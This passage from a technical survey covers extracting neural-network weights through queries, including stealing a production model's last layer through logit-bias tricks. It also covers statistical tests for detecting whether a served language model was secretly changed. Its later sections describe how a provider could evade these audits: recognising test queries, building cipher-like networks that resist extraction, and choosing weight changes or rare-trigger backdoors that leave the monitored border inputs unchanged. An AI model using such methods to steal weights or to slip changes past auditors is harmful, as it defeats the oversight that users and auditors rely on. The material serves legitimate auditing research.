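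With these changes and a more reliable way to find signs, the method extracted networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons from queries alone. With 16 neurons per layer, it stopped at the seventh layer, where it recovered only 12 of the 16 neurons, too imprecisely to continue. Small numerical errors in early layers add up, and Liu and colleagues consider them the main remaining limit on such extraction.

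Extraction is also possible when the interface returns only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". The attacker can't measure slopes, but can find the boundary between two labels by changing an input until the label flips. In a ReLU network, this boundary is flat except where it bends because a neuron switches on or off, so the bends provide the same information as folds in the raw output. A 2025 method by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and others determines neurons' signs by moving along the boundary. For trained networks, they tested this step only with access to the network's internal values.

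Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) removed the need for that access in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. They compare a neuron's recovered weight direction with the direction of the boundary on each side of a bend. Over many bends, the similarity varies more on the side where the neuron is on. In a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, 50 bends per neuron were enough to get 506 of 510 signs right. The comparison reuses points the attacker already collected, so it usually needs no extra queries. Using labels alone, they carried out full extractions of trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons.

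### The weights that extraction misses

Liu and colleagues recovered 99.68% of the weights that can affect the output in a digit classifier with eight layers of eight neurons. This figure overstates the method's value to an auditor, because the first layer is the easiest to recover and holds 6,272 of the network's 6,728 weights, not counting biases. The few missing weights are in later layers and took part in the calculation for about a quarter of randomly chosen inputs.

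Each weight connects an earlier neuron to a later one, and Liu and colleagues classify the missing weights by when these two neurons are on. The counts below are for the same classifier, first with 3,000 fold points per layer and then with 6,000. They apply to an attacker who has recovered all earlier layers perfectly.

| Class | Definition | Affects the output? | Missed with 3,000 points | Missed with 6,000 points |
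|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-effective | No input turns on both neurons | No | 104 | 102 |
| Unreachable | Some inputs turn on both, but the later neuron never switches while the earlier one is on | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Query-intensive | The later neuron does switch while the earlier one is on, but the search has not found where | Yes | 11 | 5 |

A small example shows how a change can hide in an unreachable weight. Let $u=\max(0,x)$ and $v=\max(0,x-2)$ be two neurons in the first layer, and let the network output

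$$n=\max(0,\;u+cv-1), \qquad c=0.5.$$

The later neuron $n$ switches on at $x=1$. Because $v$ is still off there, measurements at this fold don't reveal $c$. Above $x=2$, both neurons stay on and $c$ affects the output. If the provider raises $c$ from 0.5 to 5, the output at $x=3$ rises from 2.5 to 7. An auditor who compared two recoveries would find $c$ missing from both and every other weight the same.

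The outputs contain the missing information, since the slope rises by $c$ at $x=2$, where $v$ switches on. The standard algorithm doesn't use it, because it recovers a neuron's incoming weights only at that neuron's own fold. In a larger network, the change of slope at $v$'s fold would combine $v$'s effects through many later neurons, and separating them would take a different method. So "unreachable" describes a limit of present algorithms, not of query access.

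Non-effective weights are a different case, because a weight that is non-effective at its present value can become effective if it changes enough. Suppose the network also contains $t=\max(0,-x)$, which feeds into $n$ with a weight of −1. Since $t$ and $n$ are never on together, changing this weight from −1 to −3 doesn't change the network's output for any input. Changing it to 3 would turn $n$ on for every $x$ below −1/3. The weight would then be effective, and a second recovery could find it.

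The classification also depends on which inputs the attacker considers. Liu and colleagues searched a box that extends 1,000 units from the origin in each direction, far beyond normal pixel values. An auditor who searched only realistic images would count more weights as non-effective and would miss a change that affects only other inputs.

Testing the recovered network on fresh inputs shows where weights are missing. In the example, a recovery without $c$ would give the wrong output at $x=3$ both before and after the provider's change, so this error wouldn't reveal the change. To notice it, the auditor would need the served model's earlier answers for such inputs, and could compare them with the current answers without recovering any weights.

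### Smooth activations and transformer blocks

Language models mostly consist of transformer blocks, each with attention heads and a feed-forward part, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. In the feed-forward part, many current models use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. These look like a ReLU with a rounded corner, so they have no sharp fold to find. Carlini and colleagues described the use of ReLU as the one assumption fundamental to their attack.

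The curvature of a smooth neuron still reveals its weights. The second derivatives of $\phi(w\cdot x)$ form the matrix $\phi''(w\cdot x)\,ww^{\top}$. For $w=(2,-1)$, this is a multiple of

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\-2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which determines the direction of $w$ except for its sign. A whole layer adds up many such matrices, in proportions that differ between its outputs. The attacker looks for one set of directions that explains all the mixtures. According to Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Asselineau and colleagues extended extraction to networks that use GELU, SiLU and similar functions, and analysed the sign ambiguity that the symmetry of these functions causes.

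Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, applied the idea to feed-forward blocks in small image-recognition transformers. With 8,193 queries to a block, they recovered its first-layer weight directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU. These correspond to angles of about 23 and 20 degrees, so two recoveries could differ considerably even if nobody had changed the weights. They then fixed these directions, fitted the remaining weights and put the copied block into the classifier, which chose the same top label as the original for over 92% of images. A copy can therefore behave much like the original even when its weights are too inaccurate for an auditor to compare.

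Shi and Fu worked with feed-forward blocks from real language models: Qwen, Llama and Gemma. These blocks use a gated design, in which each hidden unit multiplies two learned quantities, $\mathrm{SiLU}(a\cdot x)$ and $b\cdot x$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors of weights. The activation splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{2}+\frac{z}{2}\tanh\frac{z}{2}.$$

If $a$ becomes $-a$, the first part changes sign and the second doesn't. To separate the two parts, the attacker sends both $x$ and $-x$. Half the difference between the two answers contains only the second part, which gives the size of $a$. Half their sum contains only the first part, which gives the sign of $a$.

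When Shi and Fu ran six Qwen layers in high precision, the recovered blocks had median output errors below 0.001%, but the test covered only 128 of each layer's outputs. In four experiments with the lower-precision arithmetic that real services use, the median error ranged from 0.3% to 4.6%, and none of the recoveries reproduced every stored weight. A difference between two such recoveries would be evidence of a change only if it exceeded these errors.

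Attention can be easier to extract than a feed-forward network. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention head that outputs one number. A one-token input gives that token all the attention, so such inputs reveal how the head converts tokens into output. With two tokens, the output also depends on how the head divides its attention between them. The attacker already knows what each token would contribute alone, so they can calculate the division from one answer. Undoing the softmax then gives a linear equation for the remaining weights. For vectors with $d$ entries, the attacker can recover all the weights with about $d^2$ queries and doesn't have to locate folds or estimate curvature.

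Bhattamishra and colleagues show that different weights can give the same function when there are several attention heads. For example, if two heads always divide their attention identically, a provider can move part of one head's contribution to the other without changing the total. Extracting weights from several heads therefore requires the heads to differ, and the theorem of Tran and colleagues on attention symmetries has a similar requirement.

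In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026), Zheng, Chen and Dong extract a complete block with several heads, a feed-forward network, normalization and connections that add each part's input to its output. The attacker sees only the block's output vector for the last token. The method first sends sequences that repeat one token, which reveal the combined effect of all heads. It uses this to recover the feed-forward network, then separates the heads, and finally adjusts all the weights together to fit the observed outputs. The largest block had 1.05 million weights. The method needed fewer queries than there are weights because each query returns 256 numbers.

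The table compares these experiments. All of them assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send arbitrary real-valued inputs.

| Work | Network | What the attacker sees | Arithmetic | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | One hidden layer of 128 neurons, 100,480 weights | Raw output | 64-bit | 3 million | Output error below $4\times10^{-8}$ |
| Carlini and colleagues | Three hidden layers, 1,110 weights | Raw output | 64-bit | 230,000 | Output error about $9\times10^{-8}$ |
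| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, 1.2 million weights | Raw output | 64-bit | About 200 fold points per neuron | All signs, given the weight directions |
| Liu and colleagues | Eight hidden layers of 8 neurons, about 6,800 weights | Raw output | 64-bit | About 300 million | Relative output error up to $3\times10^{-5}$ on 75% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues | Four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons | Label only | High precision | About 50 boundary bends per neuron to settle signs | Same label on over 98% of random inputs |
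| Zheng and colleagues | One transformer block, 1.05 million weights | Vector for the last token | 64-bit to 16-bit | 0.26 to 0.47 per weight | Relative output error from $2\times10^{-15}$ (64-bit) to 0.8% (BF16) |

Precision matters because most of these methods rely on small differences. Suppose the one-neuron network is part of a larger one, and the other neurons add 1 to its output. A step of 0.0005 past the fold raises the output from 1 to 1.003. BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.008, so the service returns 1 and the fold is invisible. A larger step would reveal it, but might cross another neuron's fold too. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) point out in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that the efficient query attacks on ReLU networks typically assume 64-bit arithmetic and target small or simple networks, so they don't apply to the larger 16-bit image classifiers studied in that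 paper. Zheng and colleagues cope with low precision by fitting the block to answers for widely spaced inputs.

Zheng and colleagues also mention concurrent work by Lin and colleagues, from November 2026, that extracts transformers with several layers. Those models are small and synthetic, the attacker sees the final vectors for every token, and the experiments use 128-bit arithmetic. A commercial interface, by contrast, accepts only tokens, so the attacker can't choose the vectors that enter a block. It returns at most scores for some next tokens, computed after dozens of further blocks. According to Shi and Fu, working back from a model's final outputs to those of one internal block is an unsolved problem.

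### What logits reveal about a language model

The last layer of a language model is an exception, because its outputs are the logits themselves. The rest of the model turns a prompt $p$ into a vector $g(p)$ with $h$ entries, and the last layer multiplies this by a matrix $W$ that has one row per token:

$$\text{logits}(p)=W\,g(p).$$

If $h$ were 2, the logits for every prompt would lie in one plane, even with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The logits for any third prompt would be a weighted sum of the logits for two suitable prompts. In real models, $h$ is in the thousands, which is still much smaller than the vocabulary.

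Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to recover the last layer of commercial models. They collected the logits for somewhat more than $h$ random prompts in a matrix. The number of independent columns equals $h$, but rounding makes every column look slightly independent. They therefore used the singular value decomposition, which ranks the independent directions by size, and looked for the point where the sizes drop sharply. The same decomposition yields $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible matrix with $h$ rows and columns. Changes to the earlier layers could cancel the effect of any such matrix, so the raw logits can't determine $W$ itself.

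The estimated size was within one of the true value for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method found 757 dimensions instead of 768, and a closer look showed that the model uses only 757. After allowing for $G$, the error in the recovered matrix was at least 30 times smaller than that of a random guess.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production interface that returned all the logits, but some returned log-probabilities for the top few tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. That is enough to reconstruct the remaining logits. For example, a customer can add the same large bias to a fixed reference token and four others, which brings all five into the top five. The differences between their log-probabilities then equal the differences between their original logits. Repeating this with other groups of four covers the vocabulary. Carlini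 and colleagues recovered the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models this way for under \$20. They also found the exact size $h$ of GPT-3.5-turbo for under \$200, and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under \$2,000.

OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. In the survey by Chauvin and colleagues, most endpoints returned no log-probabilities, and the rest returned them for at most 20 tokens. That is too few for this method unless the auditor can bring other tokens into the list, because each new prompt adds $h$ unknown numbers, the entries of $g(p)$, but yields at most 20 measurements. If $h$ is 2,048, each new prompt adds at least 2,028 more unknowns than measurements.

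An auditor with access to all the logits could test the last layer for changes. Recovering the layer twice would give $WG$ and $W'G'$, where $G$ and $G'$ are unknown and different, so the auditor would compare the column spaces of the two results. If the spaces differ by more than rounding can explain, someone has changed the last layer. The test would miss fine-tuning confined to the earlier layers, which would alter the answers but leave the space as it was. The last layer holds about 2% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight Llama model with 32,000 tokens and an $h$ of 4,096.

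In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found similar structure in longer texts. They studied tables with one row per prompt and one column for each combination of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the logit of that token after the prompt and the continuation. The last layer limits the number of independent rows to $h$ when the continuation is empty, but the architecture sets no such limit for longer continuations. They found that a small number of independent rows still approximates these tables well for a wide range of models. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated or nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, their follow-up from the same year, gives an efficient algorithm that learns any model with this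 property from its logits.

The algorithm produces a model that imitates the original's outputs, but it doesn't recover the original's weights. An auditor could compare two imitations to see whether a model's general behaviour had changed, but not which weights were responsible. Each imitation is also approximate, so a change that affects only a few unusual prompts could be smaller than the imitation's error.

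### Why learning from queries can still be hard

Extractions have succeeded despite several theorems that learning a neural network is computationally hard, partly because the attacker chooses the inputs. In 1993, Blum and Rivest proved that, for a given list of inputs and outputs, even deciding whether some network with three neurons fits the list is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for all cases. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that this result applies to a fixed list, which an adversary may have picked. An extraction algorithm picks its own inputs, so it can query the network directly at the folds.

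Other hardness results concern learners that receive only averages over random inputs. Carlini and colleagues mention in their 2020 paper that random networks become exponentially harder to learn in this setting as they get deeper. These averages blur the folds, while extraction examines the output at individual points.

Choosing the inputs isn't always enough to learn a network. In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka (2022) also proved a hardness result for label queries, which in learning theory return the network's numerical output for any chosen input. These queries reveal more than the label-only interface that Ito and colleagues attacked. The theorem relies on pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to produce outputs that nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish from random ones. ReLU networks with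 a fixed number of layers can compute such functions. If an algorithm could learn every network of this kind, even approximately, it could predict the outputs without the key and so break the cryptography.

A network of this kind defeats extraction because its first layers turn almost every input into a pattern of plus and minus ones before the secret part of the calculation begins. In the narrow zones between patterns, another part of the network sets the output to zero. The attacker therefore can't move a secret neuron gradually across its fold and watch the output, as the 2020 method requires. The function may still determine the weights, but no efficient algorithm can find them.

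The theorem shows that no efficient algorithm can learn certain networks, while the experiments succeed on small networks produced by ordinary training or on blocks whose inputs the attacker controls directly. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite proofs that efficient algorithms can learn shallow ReLU networks from queries, but these proofs need extra conditions, for example that the weights contain no exact coincidences. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to build a cipher into a network, but a provider could add one on purpose to prevent extraction. Success on ordinary trained networks therefore doesn't guarantee that an auditor could extract a model from a provider with something to hide.

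## Testing whether a served model has changed

Detecting a change is much easier than recovering the weights. The auditor only has to show that the model's current answers come from a different distribution than its earlier ones, and a few single-token answers to a well-chosen prompt can be enough.

A test of $\theta_0=\theta_1$ against $\theta_0\neq\theta_1$ can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm reports a change when there was none, and a missed change is the opposite error. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the auditor's whole record of answers under the old and the new weights. The best possible test satisfies

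$$\text{false alarm rate}+\text{missed change rate}=1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. In the three-token example, where the first token's probability rose from 66.5% to 68.7%, the distance for one sampled token is 0.022. The two error rates then add up to at least 0.978, and pure guessing gives 1. More samples, or better prompts, increase the distance.

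Frequent testing needs a very low false alarm rate. An hourly test with a 1% false alarm rate produces about 88 false alarms a year. Researchers often summarise false alarms and missed changes in one number, the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The methods described here assume that the provider treats the auditor's queries like everyone else's. A provider who recognised the test queries could defeat all of these methods.

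### Inputs computed from known weights

Early methods were designed for a customer who uploads a model to a cloud service and keeps a copy. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, used the copy to compute inputs on which the output depends strongly on the weights. If the weights $W$ change by a small amount $\Delta$, output $i$ for input $x$ changes by about

$$\nabla_W f_i(x)\cdot\Delta.$$

The customer doesn't know $\Delta$, so the method looks for the input with the largest gradients, measured by $S(x)=\sum_i\lVert\nabla_W f_i(x)\rVert^2$.

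In the one-neuron network $3\max(0,2x-1)$, the neuron is off at $x=0.25$, so all the gradients are zero and small weight changes have no effect. At $x=1$, the gradients for the outgoing weight, the incoming weight and the bias are 1, 3 and 3, so $S=1^2+3^2+3^2=19$. If the bias moves from −1 to −1.1, the output at $x=1$ falls from 3 to 2.7, while the output at $x=0.25$ stays at zero. But a large $S$ doesn't guarantee detection, because the effects of several changes can cancel. For example, because of the rescaling symmetry, changing the three parameters in the proportions −3, 2 and −1 has no first-order effect, since $-3\cdot1+2\cdot3-1\cdot3=0$.

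For image classifiers, He and colleagues start from an ordinary picture and adjust its pixels step by step to increase $S$, keeping the picture close to the original. A single picture leaves many neurons inactive, so the weights leading out of them don't affect the model's output for that picture. They therefore choose a small set of pictures that together activate as many neurons as possible.

One test used a face-recognition model that had been retrained to respond to a backdoor trigger. Two computed pictures revealed the change 99.8% of the time, even though the service returned only its top label and the pictures did not contain the trigger. This worked because the retraining had also shifted the model's other outputs. On a traffic-sign model altered to misread stop signs, two computed pictures almost always revealed the change, while two ordinary ones did so 10.6% of the time. Storing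 an image classifier's weights in 8 bits instead of 32 was harder to detect. One computed picture revealed it half the time, and six revealed it 99.5% of the time.

*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) also works with labels alone. It looks for inputs, called markers, that lie near the boundary between two labels, where a small shift of the boundary changes the answer. One of its algorithms alters test images just enough to change their labels. Another adds random noise to the weights of the customer's copy and keeps the images whose labels change. A third doesn't need the weights and sends images of random black and white pixels. These images look nothing like the training data, so retraining does little to keep their labels fixed.

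If each marker has an independent probability $p$ of changing its label, then $s$ markers detect the change with probability

$$1-(1-p)^s.$$

To have a 99% chance of detecting a change, the auditor needs 7 markers if each reveals it with probability $p=0.5$, and 459 if $p=0.01$. When a digit classifier was given a backdoor, its label changed for about 45% of random black-and-white images and 5% of ordinary test images. An auditor would detect the backdoor 99.7% of the time with ten of the random images and 42% of the time with ten test images.

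Very small changes went unnoticed. In one series of tests, Le Merrer and Trédan set all weights below a threshold to zero. At a threshold of 0.004, the classifier's accuracy changed slightly, but its labels for their 100 markers did not. At 0.003, the weights changed but the accuracy on 10,000 test images did not.

Both papers report that false alarms are impossible, because they assume that an unchanged model always gives the same answer to the same input. Most language-model services don't meet this condition, so an auditor has to compare distributions of answers instead.

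### Comparing samples of text

A two-sample test compares a set of answers from the reference with a set from the service to check whether both could have come from the same distribution. This is difficult for language models because they can produce so many different texts. At normal temperatures, two fifty-token answers from the same model are almost never identical, so counting exact matches reveals little.

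Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count matching positions instead. Let $A_{PQ}$ be the average number of positions at which an answer from the reference $P$ and an answer from the service $Q$ have the same token. Let $A_{PP}$ and $A_{QQ}$ be the same averages for two answers from the same source. The test estimates

$$\mathrm{MMD}=A_{PP}+A_{QQ}-2A_{PQ},$$

a form of the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the distance between two distributions. Suppose that answers are one word long, and that the reference answers "yes" half the time and the service 80% of the time. Then $A_{PP}=0.5$, $A_{QQ}=0.68$ and $A_{PQ}=0.5$, so the MMD is 0.18. With identical distributions it would be zero.

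A distance estimated from a limited number of answers is rarely exactly zero, so the auditor has to know how large it can get by chance. One way to find out is a permutation test, in which the auditor pools the two sets of answers, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates the distance for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor reports a difference. This keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%.

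Counting matches position by position can miss differences in which words occur together. Suppose one model answers "heads heads" or "tails tails", each half the time, and another gives all four combinations equally often. In both models, each word is "heads" half the time, so the MMD between them is zero even though their answers differ. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish every pair of different distributions, but found that it detected common changes with fewer samples than the alternatives.

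The test used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and sampled ten answers per prompt. At a 5% false alarm rate, it detected quantized and watermarked versions of five models with a median probability of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-generated.) It seldom detected the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the prompts were Wikipedia text.

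In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers were also less varied than those of Meta's version, and a lower sampling temperature could cause that without any change to the weights.

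### Tracking log-probabilities

A few sampled texts give only a rough picture of the probabilities behind them. Where a service returns log-probabilities, the auditor can use those directly. The method that Chauvin and colleagues call log-probability tracking sends the letter "x", asks for one token and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because the readings fluctuate, the method works with averages:

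1. Collect $N$ readings from each period, for example ten.
2. If a token is missing from one reading's list, give it the lowest log-probability in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log-probability over each period. The test score is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages.
4. Use a permutation test to find out how often chance alone gives a score that large.

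In the three-token example, the log-probabilities move from (−0.408, −1.408, −2.408) to (−0.375, −1.475, −2.475), so the score is 0.056. Whether that counts as a change depends on how much the readings normally vary.

One short prompt can be enough to detect a change because ordinary fine-tuning and quantization alter nearly all the weights, which also changes the answers to unrelated prompts. Among 16 prompts tested, the longest (33 tokens) had an AUC only about 0.01 higher than a prompt consisting of a single letter.

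Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change each method can detect. It includes 58 altered versions of each model, with changes that grow in powers of two. Some versions were fine-tuned on ordinary chat data for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. Others have random noise added to the weights, or between 0.1% and 100% of the weights set to zero. The researchers applied the benchmark to five open models with up to 8 billion weights.

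Log-probability tracking had an overall AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and 0.670 for the text comparison of Gao and colleagues. The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra test overlap, so they differ most clearly in price. At GPT-4.1 rates, a year of hourly sampling costs \$0.14 for log-probability tracking, \$146 for the text comparison and \$332 for the algebra questions. The \$0.14 covers one request an hour, so ten new readings take ten hours.

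Log-probability tracking was also the most sensitive to small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 with only 0.1% of the weights removed, while the algebra questions needed about 6% removed to reach the same AUC and the text comparison needed 50%. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. One step of LoRA changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

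Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they reported a change only if the score was above a fixed level and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. No independent record existed to check these against, so they asked several providers for confirmation. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

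### Border inputs

Most services return no log-probabilities, so B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues, uses only output tokens. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest logit.

To see why ties help, suppose the weights change from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0+\varepsilon h$, where $h$ is a direction of length one and $\varepsilon$ is small. Let $J_z$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, so that the entries of $J_zh$ are the rates at which the logits move. If the temperature is $\tau$ and the token probabilities are $p$, the signal-to-noise ratio of one sampled token is given by

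$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{\tau^2}\,h^{\top}J_z^{\top}\,\Sigma(p)\,J_z h,\qquad \Sigma(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}.$$

Apart from the factor $1/\tau^2$, this is the variance of the logits' rates of change, with each token weighted by its probability. If every logit moves by the same amount, the probabilities don't change and the variance is zero. With false alarm and missed change rates of 5% each, even the best test needs about $10.8/(\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2)$ samples.

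Lowering the temperature has two opposite effects. It magnifies differences between logits, which strengthens the signal, but it also concentrates probability on the top token, which removes the variance. The table shows the result for a model with two possible tokens when a change to the weights raises one logit by 0.001 relative to the other.

| Temperature | SNR², logits 0.1 apart | Samples needed | SNR², logits tied | Samples needed |
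|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 43 million | 0.25 | 43 million |
| 0.1 | 19.7 | 550,000 | 25 | 430,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 24 million | 2,500 | 4,300 |

Chauvin and colleagues prove that this split is general. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio goes to zero if there is a single top token, but if there is a tie, it grows without limit for almost every direction $h$. The exceptions are directions in which all the tied logits move at the same rate, which preserves the tie. These directions always form a set of lower dimension, because changing the last layer's weights for just one of the tied tokens breaks the tie. A random direction thus has probability zero of being an exception.

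Exact ties between a model's top two logits are common in practice because computers round logits, though ties would almost never occur between real numbers. Varying batches also cause small fluctuations that can tip a near-tie either way. At temperature zero, most prompts always get the same first token, but a border input, whose top two tokens are tied or nearly tied, sometimes gets one and sometimes the other. This variation makes single answers unreliable, but an auditor can use it to find the most sensitive prompts.

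The procedure has three steps:

1. Send many random one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keep those that get more than one answer. Three tries reveal an even tie between two tokens 75% of the time. A fourth try is worth its cost only if more than 75% of prompts are border inputs.
2. Choose five border inputs and record 50 answers to each as the reference.
3. For each later check, ask for three more answers to each prompt and compare them with the reference.

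After a change, the model usually answers a border input with the same one of the tied tokens every time. If the model has not changed and two tokens are equally likely, ten independent answers are all the same with probability $2\times(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 512. Ten identical answers to a border input are therefore strong evidence of a change.

Three identical answers are much weaker evidence, because an unchanged model gives them a quarter of the time when a prompt's two possible answers are equally likely. Raising an alarm whenever any of five such prompts gave three identical answers would produce a false alarm in 76% of checks. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead average the total variation distance between old and new answers over the five prompts. With equally likely answers, this average reaches 0.5 on an unchanged model only if all five prompts give three identical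 answers, which happens once in 1,024 checks.

On an enlarged TinyChange, with nine models and even smaller changes, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 and cost \$2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next best method using only output tokens was the text comparison of Gao and colleagues, adapted to temperature zero, which needed \$67 a year to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking did slightly better than B3IT where log-probabilities were available.

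Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints covering 78 models and 34 providers. With up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints and at least five on 69%. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the first token was never visible.

They tested the monitoring itself on a different, earlier group of 53 endpoints, checking each once a day for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change. Together AI's own records confirmed one of these changes, showing that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a newer model with 14 billion weights. At these endpoints' prices, hourly checks would cost an average of \$0.52 per endpoint per year.

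The results below come from different models and experiments, so they show only roughly how the methods compare.

| Method | What the auditor needs | A small change it detected | Error rates | Queries or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive inputs (He and colleagues) | Original weights; labels | Noise in 1% of the weights of a one-layer classifier | Over 95% detected; no false alarms if answers are deterministic | Up to 10 images |
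| Markers (Le Merrer and Trédan) | Original labels, and for some markers the weights | Backdoor that lowers accuracy by about 0.5 points | 99.7% detected, if markers are independent; no false alarms if answers are deterministic | 10 images |
| Text comparison (Gao and colleagues) | Sampled text | 42 steps of fine-tuning | Over 50% detected; 5% false alarms | 250 answers from each model |
| Log-probability tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | Log-probabilities | Removal of 0.1% of the weights | AUC of at least 0.9 | \$0.14 a year, one request an hour |
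| B3IT (Chauvin and colleagues) | First output token | One step of fine-tuning | AUC of 0.87 | \$2.20 a year, 15 requests an hour |

### Why identifying a model is easier

An auditor may want to know only whether a service is running the model it advertises. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tests this by asking for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet". The method first records how often each of 94 models gives each answer. It then attributes new answers to the model most likely to have produced them. With one answer to each of 40 questions, it identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for random guessing.

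In October 2026, Parikh applied the method to 96 endpoints for 13 open models, and 92 of them matched the advertised model. One of the other four was listed as Llama 4 Maverick but matched Google's Gemma 4. It also called itself Gemma 4 when asked, and its billed token counts were exactly those Gemma 4 would produce. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts, and the endpoint later disappeared. Another was probably the advertised model with its reasoning turned off. The remaining two cases are unresolved.

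But a match doesn't mean the weights are unchanged. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model. Of the 92 endpoints that matched, 18 gave detectably different answers from those providers, though they were still closer to the claimed model than to any of the other 93 models.

A change test has to find much smaller differences than identification, which can rely on the large ones between separately trained models. The KL divergence can be used to estimate how many answers each task needs. It measures how much evidence an average answer gives for one distribution over another, in units called nats. Five nats correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 150 to 1. Suppose a model answers "blue" to a question 90% of the time and another model does so 10% of the time. Each answer then gives an average of 1.76 nats, so three answers are enough to reach five. If fine-tuning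 instead lowers the first model's rate from 90% to 88%, each answer gives only 0.002 nats, and the auditor needs about 2,500 answers.

### What a positive result leaves open

A positive result doesn't show what changed, since serving software and system prompts affect the outputs too. In one of the 37 cases that log-probability tracking found, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the cause was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. According to Parikh, the AgentProv study found that a hidden system prompt made Gao and colleagues' text comparison reject unaltered models 67% of the time.

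Bills can help separate these causes, because providers usually charge for the text they add. Parikh compared the number of input tokens that different providers of the same model charged for the same message. Of 95 endpoints, 19 charged for more tokens than their peers, and 15 of those 19 still matched the claimed model. Extra tokens suggest added text or a different message format, though some models evidently had access to the current date even when the provider didn't charge for any text containing it.

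A positive result also doesn't show whether the change matters. A single step of fine-tuning on ordinary conversations is unlikely to affect any user, yet B3IT and log-probability tracking can both detect it. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with differences in accuracy on programming problems and found only a moderate correlation ($R^2=0.39$). A positive result is therefore best treated as a reason to run broader and more expensive tests.

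These tests are likely to miss some changes. A provider could make answers shorter by raising the probability of the token that ends a response, and tests that check only the first token would probably not detect this. All of these methods could miss a change that affects only the model's responses to rare triggers.

The theorem about border inputs doesn't cover deliberately chosen changes either. Changing the weights in a direction $h$ preserves a tie between two tokens, to a first approximation, if both logits move at the same rate. This condition is one linear equation in $h$, so five border inputs with two tied tokens each give five equations. In a model with billions of weights, almost as many independent directions satisfy all five. A random change has no chance of satisfying them exactly, but someone who knows the prompts can solve the equations. Even without knowing the prompts, someone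 planting a backdoor would try to keep the model's ordinary answers the same, so their changes would be far from random.

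## Changes that affect only rare inputs

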